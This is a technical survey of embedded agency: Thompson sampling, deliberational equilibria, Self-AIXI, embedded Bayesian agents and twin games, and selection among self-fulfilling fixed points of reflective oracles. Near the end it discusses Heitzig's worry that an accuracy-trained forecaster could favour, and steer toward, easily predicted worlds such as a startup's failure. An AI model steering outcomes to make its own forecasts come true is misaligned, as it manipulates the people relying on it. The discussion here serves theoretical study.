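A grain of truth is not enough for Bayes-optimal players to learn to act well. Leike and colleagues explain that such players may explore too little when a mistake could be permanent. Suppose a player can earn 0.5 per round safely, or pull a lever that will change the payoff to either 1 or 0 in every later round. If the player thinks there is a 60% chance that the payoff will be 0, pulling the lever has an expected payoff of 0.4 per round, so the player never pulls it and never learns what it does. The player's forecasts of what will happen are perfectly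 accurate, but if the lever would have changed the payoff to 1, the player misses half the available payoff forever.

In Kalai and Lehrer's setting, a player's untested fears are about how opponents would react, and those fears would be correct if the opponents had certain other strategies. In an unknown game, a player may also hold false beliefs about the rules, which no change of strategies could make correct, so play need not come to resemble an equilibrium.

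Thompson sampling, a method that dates from 1933, makes players explore more. The player repeats these steps:

1. Draw one environment at random, using the current posterior probabilities.
2. Follow the best strategy for that environment until the remaining rounds account for only a small fraction of the discounted total.
3. Update the probabilities on what has happened, and draw again.

If each round is worth 90% as much as the one before and the fraction is 1%, the player follows each strategy for 44 rounds. The fraction shrinks towards zero over time, so these periods grow longer. In the lever example, each draw has a 40% chance of picking an environment where the lever is good, so the chance that the player still hasn't pulled it after ten draws is about 0.6%.

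A program with access to the oracle can carry out Thompson sampling if the prior weights sum to 1 and it can compute them to any accuracy. Each player's true environment, including the other Thompson samplers, is then in the class. Leike and colleagues combined this with an earlier proof that Thompson sampling eventually performs nearly as well as the best strategy for the true environment. They concluded that if all players use Thompson sampling in an unknown computable game, then for every ε > 0, the probability that a given player's strategy is within ε of a best response approaches 1. If the oracle is limit-computable, these strategies are too.

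The guarantee is weaker when mistakes can be permanent, because it compares a player's future payoff only with the best payoff still available. If the lever is a trap, a Thompson sampler will almost surely pull it eventually. After that, every strategy earns 0, so the sampler's strategy counts as optimal, even though a Bayes-optimal player would still be earning 0.5 per round.

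## Can an agent act well on a prior that predicts its own actions?

A prior over the whole world includes a prediction of the agent's own next action. The agent has to choose that action while holding this prediction, and the prediction can change which action looks best.

### Death in Damascus

In Skyrms's model, a deliberating agent can use many different rules to revise the probabilities of its acts. Harper explains that a rule "seeks the good" if it raises an act's probability only when the act is better than the agent's current average, and raises the total probability of all such acts. If one of these rules leaves a state unchanged, they all do, and the state is a deliberational equilibrium. By Brouwer's theorem, at least one such equilibrium exists if the whole process is continuous.

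Suppose the man who has an appointment with Death in Damascus or Aleppo values surviving at 1 and dying at 0, and Death chose the city weeks ago from a prediction that is right 90% of the time. If the man gives probability a to going to Aleppo, he should give probability 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a), or 0.1 + 0.8a, to Death being there. Causal decision theory values each city at the probability that Death is in the other one.

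| Probability that he goes to Aleppo | Value of Damascus | Value of Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.26 |

Leaning towards either city makes the other look better. The rule in Harper's earlier example multiplies each act's probability by its value divided by the average. Under this rule, a probability of 0.3 for Aleppo becomes 0.45, then 0.49, and approaches 0.5. A man who instead became certain of whichever city looked better would switch forever. Armendt (2019) notes in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that deliberation in discrete steps can oscillate like this but converges under plausible conditions, such as revisions that shrink over time.

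The resting point need not be even odds. Let a be the man's probability that he will go to Aleppo. If avoiding the journey adds 0.2 to the value of staying, Damascus is worth 0.3 + 0.8a and Aleppo 0.9 − 0.8a. These are equal when a is 0.375, so he ends up 62.5% confident that he will stay in Damascus.

The blog post *Dicing with death* points out that when deliberation leaves the man exactly undecided, as in the original problem, something else must break the tie. His belief that he will go to each city with probability one half is correct only if the tie-breaker is equally likely to pick either. If an undecided man always stays where he is, his belief is wrong, but deliberation gives him no reason to revise it. A reflective oracle must randomise with the right odds, but Skyrms's model doesn't require the tie-breaker to do so.

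### Is the resting point rational?

Much of the debate concerns examples by the philosopher Andy Egan. In one, Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing it is worth 10 to him if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. He thinks there is a 1% chance that he is a psychopath, so pressing has an expected value of 8.9. But he also thinks that 90% of people who would press are psychopaths, and that nobody who would refrain is a psychopath. Once he is sure he will press, the expected value of pressing falls to −89.

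Egan concluded that causal decision theory recommends an irrational act. Armendt replies that the theory recommends pressing only while Johnny has his initial beliefs, and recommends refraining once he takes his own inclination to press into account. If he gives probability x to pressing, then pressing is worth 10 − 99x, so his deliberation settles when x is about 0.10.

Arntzenius (2007) argues in *No Regrets* that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision. Johnny would regret either act as soon as he was sure of it. Arntzenius therefore tentatively proposes that decision theory should evaluate the probabilities an agent assigns to its acts at the end of deliberation, rather than the acts themselves. On this view, Johnny is rational if he ends up about 10% confident that he will press. Arntzenius admits that the view is odd. It also leaves Johnny without advice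 about what to do.

In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce agrees that Johnny must process all the available information about what his acts would cause before he chooses, but thinks Johnny may then rationally choose an act he knows he will regret. At the resting point both acts have the same expected value, so either is permissible. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that Arntzenius's proposal depends on a wrong way of calculating expected utilities in many of these cases, and tentatively defends Joyce's.

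The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a case in which staying undecided is plainly a mistake. Death predicts correctly only 60% of the time, but Death's sister will kill anyone who ends up unsure where to go. Choosing either city gives a 40% chance of survival, and indecision gives none. Yet neither choice is ratifiable, meaning that whichever city the man assumes he has chosen, the other looks better. This seems a good reason not to treat equilibrium as a general requirement of rational choice.

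Another difficulty is that the changes in belief during deliberation may not be a form of learning. Johnny's changes are easy to interpret, because his opinion about himself changes only as his probability of pressing does. In Harper's game between Row and Column, Row's probability of defying rises at one stage from 0.545 to 0.624, while Row's probability that Column will back down rises from 0.692 to 0.782. If the first change explained the second and the conditional probabilities stayed fixed, the probability that Column backs down if Row defies would have to be 1.2. So some of the change in Row's beliefs comes from the revision rule rather than from the players' priors.

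Levi's view, that a deliberating agent should have no probabilities for its acts, would rule out all of these processes. The view is most plausible for the act the agent is choosing now and harder to accept for later acts. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives the example of a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms can corrupt its decisions. AIXI plans its future acts and does not predict them, so it would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. A robot that predicted its own behaviour could learn to stay out.

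### Acts the agent is sure it will not perform

Evidential decision theory values an act by what the agent would expect if it learned that it had performed the act. These expectations depend on the probability of each outcome given the act, which is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the act. If the agent is certain that it will not perform the act, this means dividing by zero.

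Suppose an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and its prior is as follows.

| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| It takes the $5 note and gets $5 | 0.9990 |
| It takes the $10 note and gets $10 | 0.0001 |
| It takes the $10 note and gets nothing | 0.0009 |

The agent might think it would take the $10 note only if it were malfunctioning, and would then probably drop it. If it assigns probability 0.001 to taking the $10 note and 0.0001 to taking and keeping it, then its expected payoff given that it takes the note is $10 × 0.0001 / 0.001 = $1. It therefore takes the $5 note, as it predicted. Its forecast was almost perfect, and nothing it sees will ever correct its opinion of the $10 note. If the probability of taking the $10 note were exactly zero, the agent could assign any value to taking it without contradicting the rest of its prior.

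An agent that starts out nearly certain that it will take the $10 note and get $10 does take it, so its prediction is also correct. Both predictions are self-consistent, but one leaves the agent with $5 less than the other.

A causal agent avoids the mistake if it has hypotheses about what each act would yield, because its choice does not change their weights. If it is 99% sure that each note is worth its face value, it expects at least $9.90 from the $10 note. But it must already have such hypotheses. An agent that is certain of its decision can compare it with the alternatives only if probabilities conditional on the rejected acts are still defined. Arntzenius notes that whether an evidential agent can avoid regret also depends partly on these probabilities.

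Meulemans and colleagues prevent division by zero by requiring the prior to give positive probability to every finite history of actions and observations, which they call a "grain of uncertainty". A prior meets this requirement if it includes one hypothesis under which everything happens at random. The prior of the agent in the table already meets it, so the requirement ensures that the value of the $10 note is defined, but not that it is accurate.

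Occasional accidents can supply the missing evidence. Wyeth considers an agent whose chosen act is sometimes replaced by another, so that every act has at least a fixed positive probability of being taken. If a program with access to a reflective oracle can generate the agent, its environment and the accidents, the agent's estimates of its acts' values converge to the correct values. For example, an agent that accidentally takes a different act in one choice out of a hundred will eventually pick up the $10 note and find that it is worth $10. Wyeth acknowledges that assuming such accidents builds in exploration without the agent having to choose it.

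### Self-AIXI

Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI in 2023. It has one Bayesian mixture over environments and another over policies, which are rules for choosing an action after each history. The second mixture predicts the agent's own behaviour. At each step, Self-AIXI does the following:

1. For each available action, it predicts what will happen next.
2. It estimates the reward from then on, assuming that its later actions will be the ones its self-model predicts.
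3. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

Self-AIXI optimises only its current action, yet under certain assumptions it eventually acts as well as AIXI, which plans its whole future. Its self-model learns from the actions it takes. Once the self-model predicts that the agent will optimise one step ahead, optimising the current action as well gives something like planning two steps ahead, and so on.

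One assumption is that the mixture over policies gives positive weight to Self-AIXI's own policy. This is the grain of truth problem again, because that policy depends on the mixture. Meulemans and colleagues point out that Catt and colleagues gave no example of a class of policies that meets this condition. In 2025, Wyeth and colleagues supplied one, the class of all policies that a program can carry out with a reflective oracle. This class contains Self-AIXI's policy for the same reason that it contains the best responses of Bayesian players. Meulemans and colleagues independently reached the same result and showed that their reflective universal inductor would also work.

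The other assumption concerns what the agent expects of itself after actions it doesn't take. Wyeth complains that this essentially assumes the conclusion, and gives an example called "sink or swim". An agent wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, arriving 1 and drowning 0. If the agent's self-model gives only a 40% chance that it would swim after jumping in, jumping has an expected value of 0.4, so the agent stays on the first island and never finds out that it would have swum.

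An agent that planned its whole future would jump, because it would plan to swim. But it would also keep returning to the irradiated room. Wyeth sees an inherent trade-off, since an agent that can learn to distrust its future self may also do so without good reason.

### One prior over actions and percepts

Self-AIXI still separates itself from its environment, because it updates its self-model only on its actions and its environment model only on its percepts (its observations and rewards). A more direct way to embed AIXI is to apply Solomonoff's prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls the resulting agent joint AIXI.

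Joint AIXI's actions are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so its hypotheses don't include the process that generates its history. Wyeth and Hutter show what can go wrong in an environment that returns each action, 0 or 1, as the reward. The joint sequence then consists of pairs of equal bits, like the sequence that Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane constructed to make Solomonoff's prior fail. Ordinary AIXI, which treats its actions as inputs and doesn't predict them, learns this environment whatever actions it takes.

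The failure may never happen in practice. An agent that always chose 1 would receive the highest reward every time, and its history would be a computable sequence, which the prior learns to predict. Wyeth and Hutter assume an adversary chooses the actions, and they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose them itself. They show that normalising the prior, as Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane did, makes it learn every deterministic environment in the class, even with adversarial actions.

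With a reflective oracle, the agent's hypotheses include its own policy, and Wyeth shows that its forecasts of actions and percepts then converge on the history that actually occurs. Using one joint prior instead of Self-AIXI's two separate ones makes little difference in this setting, because a program with the oracle can split a joint prior into a self-model and an environment model, or combine two such models into a joint prior. Each kind of prior therefore dominates the other. Wyeth says that Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is embedded, and that the agent with a joint prior can learn that it isn't.

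Even with dominance, the two priors can disagree about actions that the agent almost never takes. The joint prior gives every finite history a positive probability, so the agent never divides by zero. But an agent that read its own source code might become nearly certain of its next action, and it is an open question what happens as the probabilities of the other actions approach zero.

Wyeth's attempt to prove that self-trust leads to good behaviour has a gap at the same point. The proposed theorem was that an agent acts almost optimally if its prior gives nearly all its weight to the true environment combined with the agent's actual policy. Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent may underestimate actions outside its policy. For example, the swimmer may be correctly 99.9% sure that it will stay on the island. But its belief about what would happen if it jumped depends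 only on the remaining 0.1% of its prior, which may predict that it sinks.

### Embedded Bayesian agents

Meulemans and colleagues build a theory of games on joint priors, in which each hypothesis is a universe that includes both a policy for the agent and an environment. The agent updates on its own actions as well as its percepts, and it predicts the results of each action by conditioning on that action. Its "embedded best response" is the policy with the highest expected reward under these predictions. If every universe is deterministic, considering an action means discarding the universes in which the agent does something else. The agent then picks the action for which the remaining universes have the highest average reward.

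An agent whose prior predicts its own actions behaves exactly like a conventional Bayesian agent if the prior contains no link between its policy and its environment. Meulemans and colleagues measure this link by comparing the weight of a universe with the product of the weights of its policy and environment. Suppose the prior gives weight ½ to a universe where the agent and its opponent both cooperate, and ½ to one where both defect. Each policy and each environment has weight ½, so the product is ¼. Each universe is therefore twice as likely as it would be without the link, which counts as one bit of similarity.

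A universal prior always contains such links, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same agent. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Suppose the agent gives probability α to facing an exact copy and otherwise treats the opponent's policy as an independent draw from the same prior, under which a policy cooperates with probability c. Then:

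- If the agent cooperates, the opponent cooperates with probability α + (1 − α)c, so cooperating is worth 2α + 2(1 − α)c.
- If the agent defects, the opponent cooperates with probability (1 − α)c, so defecting is worth 1 + 2(1 − α)c.

Cooperating is better if α is above ½. For example, with α = 0.6 and c = 0.5, cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting is worth 1.4. A causal agent uses the same probability of cooperation in both calculations, so it always finds defecting better by 1.

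Meulemans and colleagues also analyse a repeated version in which the players care only about the current round and don't know at first that they are identical. Each round in which they make the same move is evidence that they are identical. Let m be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would have defected in every round so far. The players defect until α exceeds m/(1 + m), and then cooperate forever.

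Suppose α is 0.2 and m falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 over the first three rounds. The threshold is about 0.23 after two rounds, so the agents still defect, but it drops to about 0.17 after the third and they start to cooperate. If the prior instead gave weight 0.3 to policies that always defect against a defector, m could never fall below 0.3. The same agents would then defect forever, although their predictions would be accurate in either case.

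Evidential choice does worse in another case, described by Arntzenius. Mary must bet on either the Yankees or the Red Sox in each of a series of games, and she knows that the Yankees win 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win it. The Red Sox bet pays more if she hears that she will win and loses less if she hears that she will lose, so as an evidential agent she always bets on the Red Sox. She loses 70 cents per game on average, but would gain 70 cents if she ignored the predictor and bet on the Yankees.

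### Embedded equilibria

An ε-subjective embedded equilibrium is a set of policies and priors, one of each per agent, that meets two conditions:

1. Each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own prior.
2. Each agent's prior gives every set of possible histories a probability within ε of the actual one.

In an exact subjective embedded equilibrium, the probability an agent's prior gives to each of its actions equals the probability that it takes that action. An agent that never defects must then give defection a probability of zero, so its expectations about what would happen if it defected need a separate definition. Meulemans and colleagues define them by taking the limit of a sequence of priors that give every action positive probability.

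Mutual cooperation between twins is such an equilibrium if the priors in the sequence give probability 1 − r to both cooperating and r to both defecting, with r approaching zero. For any r above zero, an agent that defects is certain that its twin defects too, so it expects 1 from defecting and 2 from cooperating. If the priors instead give probability r to only this agent defecting, the limit is the same, but the agent expects 3 from defecting, so mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. The two sequences differ only in what the twin does when this agent defects, and the probability of that defection approaches zero in both.

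An embedded equilibrium removes this freedom by giving all the agents the same distribution over possible universes. The agents predict what follows an act using the true probabilities if the act has positive probability in actual play, and using the shared distribution otherwise. Each policy must be a best response to these predictions. Any Nash equilibrium qualifies if the shared distribution treats the other players' policies as fixed, and cooperation between twins qualifies if the distribution makes their actions match. The agents' experience alone does not determine the shared distribution, but Meulemans and colleagues say that nature or a designer might impose one, for example through genetic kinship.

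Their main convergence theorem covers repeated games in which the agents know their own payoffs and see every move. If each agent's prior contains a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty, then for every ε > 0 there is a time after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, the agents are in an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium of the rest of the game. If they all have the same prior, their play also comes close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium.

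The theorem doesn't constrain beliefs about the results of acts off the path of play. If an agent gives an act a probability of 0.001, even a completely wrong belief about the act's results adds at most 0.001 to the agent's prediction error. As the agent becomes surer that it won't perform the act, this added error shrinks, but the belief can stay just as wrong.

This did little harm to Kalai and Lehrer's players, because their play still resembled that of a Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues show that embedded agents have no such guarantee, since some subjective embedded equilibria produce play that no embedded equilibrium matches.

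An embedded agent and a conventional Bayesian agent can both correctly predict mutual cooperation with a twin in every round, yet cooperate for different reasons. The embedded agent thinks that cooperating is only evidence of what its twin will do. If the rules of the game are unknown, the conventional agent can also learn to cooperate, by coming to believe that its environment copies its actions. It then falsely believes that cooperating causes its twin to cooperate.

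## How many fixed points are there, and what picks one?

Twins can correctly expect mutual cooperation or, with a slightly different prior, mutual defection. Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems guarantee at least one self-consistent belief but allow many, so choosing the reasoner's prior may require a criterion beyond self-consistency.

### A program that repeats the oracle's answer

The liar program L outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer, so only one probability is consistent. Let M instead output the answer itself, so M = O(M, ½). If the query returns 1 with probability x, M also outputs 1 with probability x.

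- If x is above ½, the oracle must always return 1, so x is 1.
- If x is below ½, the oracle must always return 0, so x is 0.
- If x is ½, the oracle may randomise, and a fair coin toss is consistent.

The forum post *a correlated analogue of reflective oracles* uses this program to show that the set of reflective oracles is not convex. Some oracles return 1 to this query with probability 0, others with probability ½, but none with probability ¼. Kakutani's theorem requires each value of the map to be a convex set but does not guarantee that the set of fixed points is convex.

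The post adds that there is in general no continuous way to choose an oracle. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability c + 0.2x, where x is the probability that the oracle returns 1 when the program queries it about itself with threshold ½. Then x must be 0 if c is below 0.3 and 1 if c is above 0.5. In between, x can be 0, 1, or a third value that falls from 1 to 0 as c rises. Any rule that chooses an x for each c must therefore jump somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5. An agent whose policy affects c could abruptly change the oracle's answers by changing its policy very slightly, which makes such decision problems hard to analyse.

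### The stag hunt

Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does. A hunter who chooses stag gets 4 if the other also chooses stag, and 0 otherwise.

If the other hunter chooses stag with probability p, stag is worth 4p on average, so it is the better choice when p is above ¾. This gives three Nash equilibria:

| Each hunter's probability of stag | Average payoff to each |
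|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| ¾ | 3 |
| 0 | 3 |

At the middle fixed point, both hunters choose stag 9 times in 16, but 6 times in 16 one of them hunts stag alone and gets nothing.

*Reflective Oracles* proved that every Nash equilibrium of such a game arises from some reflective oracle, so choosing an oracle for the hunters means choosing their equilibrium. With one oracle they both hunt stag and get 4 each, and with another they both hunt hare and get 3 each. Their forecasts of each other are exactly right in both cases, so even when they hunt hare, neither will see any evidence against its forecast.

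The choices multiply across games because one oracle answers queries about all of them. Twenty stag hunts between separate pairs of hunters have 3²⁰ combinations of equilibria, or about 3.5 billion.

### Programs that never halt

Multiple fixed points can also arise without self-reference. If a program loops forever without calling the oracle, its completed probability can be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose a hunter's companion runs such a program. The hunter chooses stag if the oracle completes the program to stag with probability 0.8 and hare if that probability is 0.7, but no fact about the companion makes either number correct.

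Wyeth and colleagues ask which distributions belong to the reflective class whichever oracle we use. The computable distributions do, but we don't know whether any others do. We also don't know how special reflective oracles are among the possible solutions to the grain of truth problem.

The reflective universal inductor removes this freedom, but Meulemans and colleagues left open whether a given prior has only one such inductor. At least some priors have more than one. For example, suppose a prior gives a weight of 0.6 to a program that queries the oracle on whether the mixture gives a first bit of 1 a probability above ½, then outputs 1 as its own first bit if so and 0 if not.

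- If the oracle returns 1, the mixture gives 1 a probability of at least 0.6, so the answer is correct.
- If the oracle returns 0, the mixture gives 1 a probability of at most 0.4, so this answer is correct too.

In each case, Kakutani's theorem guarantees consistent answers to all the other queries. The same prior therefore has at least two inductors, and they disagree about the first bit. This can also happen with the standard weights 1/2ᴷ if the programming language describes the program in one bit. The program's weight is then ½, and the other weights sum to less than ½. In a more ordinary language, the program would have a tiny weight and this argument would not apply.

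### When there is only one

A reaction function has at most one fixed point if it is a contraction, meaning that it multiplies the distance between any two beliefs by at most a constant c below 1. Stefan Banach published a proof in 1922 that a contraction also has at least one fixed point if the space of beliefs is complete, meaning that it has no missing limit points. Unlike Brouwer's theorem, Banach's doesn't require the space to be compact.

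A program M that queries the oracle about its own output generally prevents this. If the oracle assigns probability 0.49 to M outputting 1, it returns 0 and so does M. If it assigns 0.51, both return 1. A change of 0.02 in the assigned probability therefore changes the actual probability from 0 to 1. Assigned probabilities closer to ½ produce the same jump from an even smaller change, so no constant c can bound the ratio, let alone one below 1. Mixing M with other hypotheses makes the jump smaller but doesn't remove it.

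A map that is not a contraction can still have only one fixed point. The liar program magnifies small differences just as much as M does, but its output probability falls as the oracle's belief rises, and a falling function can meet the line y = p only once. For a single probability, two fixed points are possible only if the average slope of f between them is 1. In Heitzig's formula for the founder whose startup has self-consistent forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the slope of f at those points is about 0.49, 1.17 and 0.79. To produce all three, her investors need to react only slightly more than one for one to changes in the forecast, over part of the range.

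### Rules for choosing

A rule that picks one fixed point needs something beyond the fixed-point condition. In the stag hunt, the main candidates compare as follows:

| Rule | What someone must supply | Choice in the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Stipulate an oracle | The oracle | Whatever the oracle contains |
| Tracing procedure | A starting belief | Hare if the starting probability of stag is below ¾, stag if it is above |
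| Best accuracy score | A scoring rule | Stag or hare, but not the mixture |
| Smoothed best response | How sharply players respond to payoffs, and sometimes a starting belief | Usually hare |

An agent could also choose the fixed point with the highest expected utility, which here is joint stag.

Stipulation can be precise. The algorithm that Leike and colleagues used to approximate an oracle always arrives at a particular oracle, but it does so by trying possible answers in a fixed order that has nothing to do with hunting. If 1 stands for stag, the hunters end up with hare when the algorithm tries low probabilities first, and with stag when it tries high ones first.

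#### The tracing procedure

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed the tracing procedure, set out in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), to turn a starting belief gradually into an equilibrium. It uses a series of games indexed by a number t that rises from 0 to 1. An act's payoff in game t is (1 − t) times what it would earn against the starting belief, plus t times what it would earn against the other player's actual strategy. The procedure follows the equilibrium from t = 0, where the players respond only to the starting belief, to t = 1, where they play the real game.

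Suppose each hunter starts by giving the other a probability of ½ of choosing stag. At t = 0, stag is worth 2 and hare 3, so both choose hare. While both choose hare, stag is worth 2(1 − t), which falls as t increases, so the procedure ends with both hunting hare. If the starting probability is 0.8, stag is worth 3.2 at first and both choose it. Its value is then 3.2(1 − t) + 4t, which rises to 4, so they end with stag. At exactly ¾, the procedure can follow several paths, and Harsanyi and Selten have a second version of it for such cases.

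They also derive the starting belief from the payoffs. They treat a hunter as equally likely to hold any belief about what the other will choose, from certainty of hare to certainty of stag. Stag is the better choice when the believed probability that the other chooses stag is above ¾. This is true of a quarter of the beliefs, so the starting probability of stag is ¼ and the procedure selects hare. Their complete theory still selects stag in this game, because it gives priority to an equilibrium that is better for every player.

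For an embedded reasoner, tracing mostly replaces the problem of choosing a prior with that of choosing a belief to trace from. Harsanyi and Selten's method for setting the starting belief needs a list of players and payoffs, which a prior over all programs doesn't have.

#### The most accurate fixed point

Every fixed point is a correct forecast, but some have lower expected log loss. A correct forecast of ½ has an expected loss of one bit, and a correct forecast of 0 or 1 has none. For M, minimising expected loss therefore rules out ½ but leaves both 0 and 1. In the stag hunt, it rules out the mixed fixed point, where the expected loss is about 0.81 bits per hunter, but leaves the other two.

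The founder's case also ends in a tie, because forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 each lose about 0.47 bits on average, while 0.8 loses about 0.72. If the pessimistic fixed point were 0.05 instead of 0.1, its loss would be only 0.29 bits. The rule would then select the forecast that the startup will almost certainly fail, and that forecast would make itself true. Heitzig warns that a forecaster trained on accuracy could come to favor worlds that are easy to predict. A good score seems a poor reason to prefer a world in which the startup fails.

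#### Smoothed best responses

A best response switches suddenly from one act to another. Smoothing it makes better acts more likely without making them certain. A common formula, called softmax, gives each act a probability proportional to e raised to the power β times its expected payoff, where β measures how sharply the player responds to payoffs. In the stag hunt, a self-consistent probability of stag then satisfies

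p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(4p − 3))).

The slope of the right-hand side is never more than β, so the function is a contraction whenever β is below 1. The solutions are approximately:

| β | Self-consistent probabilities of stag |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | almost 0, 0.83 and 0.99 |

The two higher solutions appear once β reaches about 3.6. If we start at β = 0, where the players ignore payoffs, and follow the solution as β rises, we end near hare. With β = 5 and a starting belief of 0.9, repeatedly applying the formula leads to 0.99 instead.

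*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) applies the same idea to a contest between written strategies. In each round, one player reads the other's strategy and decides whether to share an endowment with them or take all of it. A language model reads both documents and works out what the first player's strategy implies. Anyone choosing a strategy to submit has to guess what others will submit, and they are guessing too. Glass calls a belief an equilibrium if, when everyone holds it and chooses by softmax, the strategies they submit have the distribution they expected. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such a belief exists, because the softmax map is continuous.

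Softmax smoothing removes some equilibria. In the contest with nine strategies, "everyone always takes" is a Nash equilibrium because nobody gains by being the only one to share. It is not a softmax equilibrium, because a self-reproducing belief under softmax gives every strategy some probability, and against such a mixture always taking earns less than a strategy that shares selectively.

The softmax map can still have more than one fixed point. At β = 20, repeatedly applying it to 2,000 random starting beliefs led to two different self-reproducing beliefs. About 80% of the starts ended with three conditional strategies in equal shares, including one that takes from unconditional sharers because they subsidise takers. The other 20% ended with a mixture that includes a strategy called Chivalry, which takes from anyone who would take from an unconditional sharer. The starting shares of these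 two rival strategies alone predicted the outcome for 91% of the starts. Glass concludes that when the equation has several solutions, the prior determines which one the reasoning reaches. Using the equation to define the prior would then be circular.

Diversity among the players can reduce the number of solutions. In Glass's calculations, the second solution disappears if about 11% of the people submitting strategies care about everyone's total payoff instead of their own.

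The contest also includes a strategy similar to M, called Mirror, which shares if and only if the other player would share with it. When two copies of Mirror meet, sharing and taking are both consistent, and no finite chain of reasoning decides between them. The language model that judged the contest chose sharing, as did two others that Glass tried. Mirror specifies only the condition, so Glass attributes this choice to the judge, which is in effect a stipulated oracle.

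#### Small errors

Another way to remove fixed points is to require them to survive small mistakes. The *MIRIx Stanford report* (2015) adapts trembling-hand perfection from game theory. It adds a little noise to the oracle calls, finds a reflective oracle for the noisy programs, and keeps only the limits of these oracles as the noise disappears.

This requirement would rule out an equilibrium in a stag hunt where hunting hare had a payoff of 0. Both hunting hare would still be a Nash equilibrium, since hunting stag alone would also yield 0. But if each hunter had even a small chance of choosing stag by mistake, stag would be strictly better, so the hare equilibrium would not meet the requirement. In the original game, all three equilibria meet it, so all three answers for M remain.

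### Mixing the solutions

The hunters could also let one coin toss decide whether both hunt stag or both hunt hare. A single reflective oracle can't do this, because its answers to different calls are independent. If each hunter independently chose stag with probability ½, stag would be worth only 2 to the other, and both would prefer hare.

The forum post *a correlated analogue of reflective oracles* therefore uses an oracle whose complete set of answers is drawn at random. Each answer must be correct given that the oracle has returned it. If a hunter's instruction is stag, the other hunter has the same instruction, so stag is worth 4. If it is hare, the other hunter hunts hare too, so stag would be worth 0. Both instructions are worth following, even if one is more likely to be drawn than the other.

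Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. The post proves that any weighted average of two such distributions is another one, so the set of them is convex. The post avoids the liar paradox by forbidding a program's query from depending on the probabilities of that program's own answer, which excludes both L and M. Approximate correlated equilibria are easier to compute than Nash equilibria, and the post conjectures that the same holds for these distributions when the list of queries is finite. However, the hunters go from three solutions to infinitely many, one for each bias of the coin, and something must still determine the bias.

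### Announcing a set

Heitzig thinks a forecaster should not choose among self-fulfilling answers, because the choice lets it steer the world. Heitzig proposes that it instead announce a set of probabilities, determined by a rule that leaves it nothing to choose.

Let f(C) be the probability the event would have if the forecaster announced the set C. If C is empty, the forecaster has declined to answer, and f(∅) is the baseline probability. For the founder, the baseline is 0.4.

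Requiring only that f(C) belong to C does not determine C. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 always meets this condition, and in the founder's case {0.1} and {0.9} do too. Neither {0.1} nor {0.9} contains the other, so there is no smallest acceptable set, and the forecaster would still have to choose.

Heitzig's condition also covers what people might do with the announcement. Someone who hears C may narrow it down to a smaller set C′ and act on that. The condition is

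C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

In words, C must contain every probability that could result from acting on some part of C, and no others.

F(C) denotes the right-hand side. A larger set has more subsets, so enlarging C never removes elements from F(C). The Knaster–Tarski theorem applies to maps with this property on a complete lattice, which is an ordered collection where every family of members has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The sets of probabilities form such a lattice, with unions and intersections as the bounds. F therefore has a least fixed point, which is contained in all the others.

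The proof is short and doesn't require f to be continuous:

1. Let S be the intersection of all sets C for which F(C) is contained in C.
2. S is contained in each such C, so F(S) is contained in F(C), and therefore in C. Since this holds for every such C, F(S) is contained in S.
3. Applying F to both sides, F(F(S)) is contained in F(S). So F(S) is one of the sets in step 1, and S is contained in it.
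4. S and F(S) contain each other, so they are equal.

If announcements have no effect, f is constant and the least fixed point contains a single number, the ordinary forecast.

In the founder's case, announcing the baseline of 0.40 would lower her chance of success to about 0.31. Announcing 0.31 would lower it to 0.23, and further corrections would approach 0.1. Heitzig also assumes that a vague announcement unsettles her and pulls the probability back towards 0.4. The least fixed point then consists of everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered values up to 0.40. It contains 0.1 but not the optimistic forecasts of 0.8 and 0.9, because the set grows outwards from the baseline, which is below 0.8.

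A second version of the rule finds the smallest self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent single forecast. For the founder, this is the interval from 0.10 to 0.90. Heitzig accepts that which version to use is a modelling choice. The first omits forecasts that would have been correct, and the second gives the founder very little information.

The first version's result also depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a forecaster announces the probability that each hunter will choose stag. If hunters who hear no forecast always choose hare, the least fixed point is {0}, and if they always choose stag, it is {1}. This dependence is reasonable for a public forecaster, who can stay silent. It is harder to interpret for an embedded reasoner, because f(∅) would have to describe what happens when the reasoner acts without any beliefs.

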